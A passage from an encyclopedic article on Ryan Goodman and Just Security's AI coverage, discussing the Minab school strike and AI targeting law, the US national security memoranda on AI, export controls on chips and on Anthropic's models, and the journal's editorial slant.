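The treaty's presumption of civilian status explicitly protects schools, and Orenstein thought it clearly covered this one. But the presumption alone might not have stopped the strike, because it helps when someone has doubts, and an officer who saw a military label in the database may have had none. The duty to take precautions in attack requires officers to look for reasons to doubt, because they must do everything feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm.

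The Pentagon's 2023 revision gives examples of such precautions. Officers can review the reliability of the information behind a target, check its location against no-strike lists, re-examine previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, or gather new images. All of these seem to have been feasible at Minab. The school was a fixed building, and commercial images from 2018 already showed its painted walls and football pitch. Orenstein found the use of years-old data hard to reconcile with the duty to verify.

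The best counterargument is that important facts are still missing. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told lawmakers in May that the investigation was "complex" because the building stood on an active cruise missile base. Duke University's *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026) defends him and objects to early accusations of war crimes. The base next door was a lawful target, and planners may have had little time per target on the opening day. But that does not explain why nobody had corrected the record in the years before.

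A breach of these rules is not automatically a war crime. Orenstein thought a mistaken database entry fell well short of an intentional attack on civilians and considered a US military charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a different war crime, launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The reports of ignored warnings strengthen the case for recklessness, but a general warning about old data does not prove that a commander knew about the school.

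Orenstein also applied the law to AI, writing that if Maven took in the old label without checking it, the software may have given a human error "a false aura of analytical confidence". He insisted that a person must remain accountable for approving each target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts more weight on speed, arguing that AI turns faulty intelligence into decisions faster and leaves fewer opportunities to verify it.

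Other Just Security authors have written about related problems. Lena Trabucco discussed human judgment and autonomous weapons in October 2025. In April 2026, Michael Loftus described recognizing protected emblems, such as the red cross on an ambulance, as a feasible precaution neglected in targeting algorithms. Oona Hathaway, Max Pushkin and Kegan Strawn published questions for Congress on AI targeting and civilian protection on 2 November 2026. Goodman is not credited as an author of any of these articles, and the arguments are the writers' own.

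### Goodman on the Iran war

Goodman has written and spoken about the conduct of the war, usually with others. He published a targeting primer in Just Security with Bridgeman and Schmitt, his former opponent in the kill-or-capture debate. In April the three also wrote *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations in the Iran Conflict* (2026). He hosted a Just Security podcast on whether the United States had violated the law of armed conflict.

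He was more direct about Hegseth, who had promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". Giving no quarter means refusing to take prisoners, and the law forbids even threatening it. According to Common Dreams, Goodman told Axios that Hegseth was "putting the American military on a track to lawlessness". The remark is consistent with his 2013 article, in which he used the ban on denying quarter to support the wider rule against needless killing. It is unclear whether he has taken a public position on the Minab strike or on Maven's part in it.

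## Just Security's AI coverage under his co-editorship

In a January 2025 editorial announcement, *Announcing Just Security's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative*, Bridgeman and Goodman (2025) promised "rigorous analysis" of how fast-moving technology affects security, democracy, foreign policy and rights. They also wanted to bring technologists and policymakers into conversation. They took no position on how governments should regulate AI.

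They named Brianna Rosen as the initiative's first director. She had joined the journal in 2021 and advised the US and British governments on global AI governance. She also runs the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy, according to a biography on the website of the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. The initiative and its launch partner, Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, planned a series of talks by officials, industry leaders and academics.

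One of the speakers was David Koh, Singapore's chief of cybersecurity, whose remarks appear in Just Security's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative. The initiative also produced podcasts and a series on quantum computing, including an article urging allied militaries to prepare for quantum computers that could break their encryption. Rosen interviewed Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, for a podcast in June 2025, and was the guest on an earlier episode about the AI summit in Paris. By July 2026, Just Security had filed 26 items under the initiative.

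### What the AI archive contains

On 29 November 2026, Just Security's AI archive had 187 entries: one from 2020, 12 from 2021, five from 2022, 23 from 2023, 32 from 2024, 38 from 2025 and 76 from 2026. The archive is a selection, so the low early numbers may partly reflect what its compilers chose to include. The entries fall into six groups.

| Subject | Entries | Of these, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
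| Governance, regulation and competition between countries | 75 | 22 |
| Military, intelligence and other security matters | 58 | 31 |
| Democracy, elections and AI in government | 21 | 5 |
| Surveillance and borders | 11 | 4 |
| Online platforms | 4 | 2 |
| Other subjects, including liability and crime | 18 | 12 |

The first two groups make up about 70% of the archive. Surveillance, the subject of Goodman's only signed AI article, makes up a small share. Some of the growth in 2026 was a response to the news, and eight titles that year named Anthropic or one of its models. Across all years, eleven titles name China.

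Rosen appears in 14 entries as author, interviewer or guest. Faiza Patel wrote or co-wrote 11. She directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal think tank. Rosen and Patel have both shaped the coverage far more visibly than Goodman has.

### A symposium, a series and a syllabus

Just Security held a symposium on AI governance in October 2023. In its *Introduction to Symposium Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Rosen used "AI power" to mean AI's potential to shape people's prospects, options and attitudes. She worried that the few countries and companies with the hardware and data needed for AI were also dominating the debate about the rules. She also asked who has the proper authority to use this power, and under what conditions.

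By early January 2024, six articles had followed. According to Just Security's *Governing Artificial Intelligence Symposium*, John Zerilli treated AI in government as a response to the problem of dispensing justice at scale. Gavin Wilde, who was more worried about war, argued that states may face catastrophe unless they find new ways to think about signals and intentions once AI is involved. Talita de Souza Dias and Rashmin Sagoo proposed international law as a starting point for governing AI.

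By 2026 Just Security was focusing more on what should follow when an AI risk turns into real harm, the subject of its *Accountable Artificial Intelligence Series* (2026), which began on 28 September. The editors had renamed the series "Filling the Accountability Gap in AI Governance" by November. In *The AI Governance Momentum*, Owono (2026) gave it the practical aim of working out what a global, multi-stakeholder accountability mechanism should look like.

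Julie Owono had argued in Just Security in March that AI companies' internal checks often fall short. One of her examples was OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are not public. She had made a similar argument about social media companies in 2022, writing that their private rules could work only with effective outside accountability.

Other contributors wrote about legal liability for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In October 2026, Gabe Weil proposed three legal changes to make companies answer for these agents. In December, Rossini (2026) found in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

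The journal also produces reading lists for teachers. Just Security's *“In Focus” Syllabus Supplements* (2026), last updated in August, has 29 main readings on AI, technology and national security, published between October 2025 and July 2026. Its five sections cover:

- military AI and the laws of war
- counterterrorism and international institutions
- diplomacy and competition between great powers
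- technology companies
- cyber strategy

The list includes Bridgeman's article on the Anthropic designation but not Goodman and Weissmann's article. It has no section on surveillance of Americans.

### Military AI summits

The journal has followed the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments, companies and academics discuss possible rules. More than 2,000 experts from over 90 countries attended the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, according to the Just Security podcast. Rosen and Bridgeman took part, then wrote together about putting principles for responsible use into practice.

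Before the third summit, in February 2026, Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury described it as a "unique forum" for experts to talk with governments, according to Just Security's *AI and National Security Syllabus Supplement*. Zena Assaad was more sceptical afterwards, in an article on "AI hype" at the summit. In July, Vestner and Cleobury wrote that multilateral work on military AI was at a crossroads. Goodman is not credited on any of this coverage.

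### The national security memorandum on AI

President Biden's White House released its national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, the first comprehensive US strategy for AI in defence and intelligence systems. A companion framework prohibited some uses and required extra safeguards for "high-impact" ones, such as putting people on watchlists, but agencies could waive those safeguards if they thought an important mission required it.

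Just Security asked ten experts, not including Goodman, for their reactions and published them the next day as *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*. Most welcomed at least part of the policy, but four (Rosen, Patel, Ashley Deeks and Patrick Toomey) objected to the lack of outside oversight.

Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, described a "double black box", in which it is hard to see how an AI system reaches its results and the agency using it also works in secret. The memorandum required reports to the president or the national security adviser, but she found no duty to report to Congress. Rosen warned that intelligence agencies would be "grading [their] own homework" if they supervised their own waivers.

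Patel and Toomey, of the American Civil Liberties Union, also thought the prohibitions were too narrow. One barred agencies from using AI to target a person based "solely" on the exercise of constitutional rights. An agency that monitored a protester because of her speeches and because she once travelled to a country of interest could avoid this prohibition by saying the speeches were not its only reason.

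Others in the forum had different priorities. Brandon Pugh, of the R Street Institute, feared that the restrictions could hold back useful technology while China ignored such limits. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, thought the U.S. government talked too much about norms and did too little to help poorer countries build AI. Keith Dear, a former adviser to the British prime minister, expected American leadership to protect allies but also make them more dependent. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, wanted binding treaties.

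Pugh's concern is a better argument against broad prohibitions than against oversight. An agency can tell Congress which high-impact systems it uses, and how often it waives the safeguards, without delaying a system or revealing its methods to China.

Patel also warned that the policy might not survive a change of administration. It lasted until 5 June 2026, when President Trump rescinded it and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Under the replacement, agencies must adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, make sure that no company can disable a system they rely on, and generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. The memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

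Experts disagree about how much has changed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change because both presidents wanted humans to remain accountable, though he doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out the policy (*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Council on Foreign Relations). In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thought Congress should set the limits on surveillance. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, titling its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

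Horowitz is right about the general principle, but EPIC has the better case on specific safeguards. Trump's memorandum has no list of prohibited uses and leaves detailed rules to later policies and a classified annex. It requires agencies to report contract exceptions to White House officials, but again does not require them to report to Congress. The gap that Deeks identified in 2024 therefore remains.

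### Export controls on chips and models

Export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. Much of the debate has been about AI chips for China. In September 2025, Janet Egan rejected the argument, made by those who favour sales, that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy it. Her article, *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, appears in Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology*. Sylvia Chen and Peter Tozzi wrote in July 2026 about making controls on chipmaking equipment effective.

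Michael Schiffer was more sceptical, arguing in August 2026 that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI, according to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Claudia Wilson and Emmie Hine had made a narrower objection in February 2025, that controls on open-source models would not win the AI race. These positions are partly compatible, since selling chips may not bring lasting influence over China and banning the sales may still not keep the United States ahead.

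Export controls are harder to apply to an AI model than to a chip. If an engineer emails a weapon design abroad, the government can identify a sender, a document and a recipient, but a chatbot can produce a new answer for anyone who asks. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel wrote in December 2025 that the existing rules are "ill-suited" to such systems. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later quoted the passage.

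On 12 June 2026, six months after their article, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. According to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Anthropic disabled both models entirely because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

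Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, analysed the order three days later in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government had not published the order or its legal basis. Because press reports said the commerce secretary had issued it, Egan thought its most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often done this by letter to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

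Egan therefore considered the method familiar but the order's breadth unprecedented. A letter about chips might name one factory in China, while this order also covered an Indian engineer using Claude in California. He found the order a remarkable contrast with the administration's earlier policy, since in May 2025 the department had announced it would rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" export rule for burdening American companies.

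Egan also questioned why the government had singled out Anthropic. The company said the order was about reported ways to bypass its safety controls, and it considered these bypasses minor and common to other models. Some people suspected that the administration was targeting Anthropic after the supply chain risk designation, but Egan did not endorse that suspicion. He wanted the department to explain the threat publicly and say what would fix it and whether other companies' models had the same problem.

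He was right about the statute. The department's letter cited its power to impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It also relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners. The Cato Institute doubted that the law applied to AI models and argued that such restrictions, if lawful and necessary, should cover many more models from other companies.

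The government had some reason for secrecy, because details of a working bypass could help people misuse the models. But it could have answered Egan's questions without describing the technique.

These arguments are their writers' own, and Goodman does not appear to have taken a public position on the memorandum or export controls.

### Editorial slant

The journal, based at the Reiss Center on Law and Security, describes itself as a forum for rigorous analysis that promotes "principled and pragmatic solutions". That leaves room for disagreement, but some concerns recur in its AI coverage. Twelve titles in the archive contain "oversight", "transparency", "accountability" or "accountable", while six contain "race". Titles are a crude measure, since an article can discuss oversight without naming it in its title, and a writer may mention the AI race only to criticise the idea.

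Coverage of Anthropic's designation is the clearest evidence of a slant. Bridgeman treated it as an abuse of a national security power, according to Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology*. Koh and his co-authors argued that it violated statutory limits, the First Amendment and the ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people or groups without a trial. No title in the archive suggests a defence of the designation, although two of three appeals judges later upheld it under one of the two laws. An article defending it would have helped readers. Bridgeman and Koh both served under Obama, which may add to suspicions of partisanship.

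Just Security was publishing work on AI oversight well before Trump's second term. In 2021 Corin Stone wrote five articles on AI in the intelligence agencies, the last of them about oversight. Patel and Toomey criticised national security exemptions while Biden was president, and the 2024 forum included sharp criticism of his memorandum. The journal also published Keegan McBride and Dean Ball's argument that the United States must win the race in open-source AI. In June 2026 Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat wrote that Trump had drawn "the right map" for AI oversight, though she thought he had stopped too soon. This record is better explained by a preference for legal limits on the executive than by loyalty to one party.

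It is harder to tell how much of that preference is Goodman's, because the archive does not show which articles the editors commissioned or rejected, or who made each decision. Rosen has directed the AI initiative, and she and Clara Apt are credited with compiling the archive. Goodman's questions to Congress suggest that he shares the interest in oversight. But he has signed nothing comparable on chip sales or developers' liability, so the journal's articles on those subjects are poor evidence of his views.
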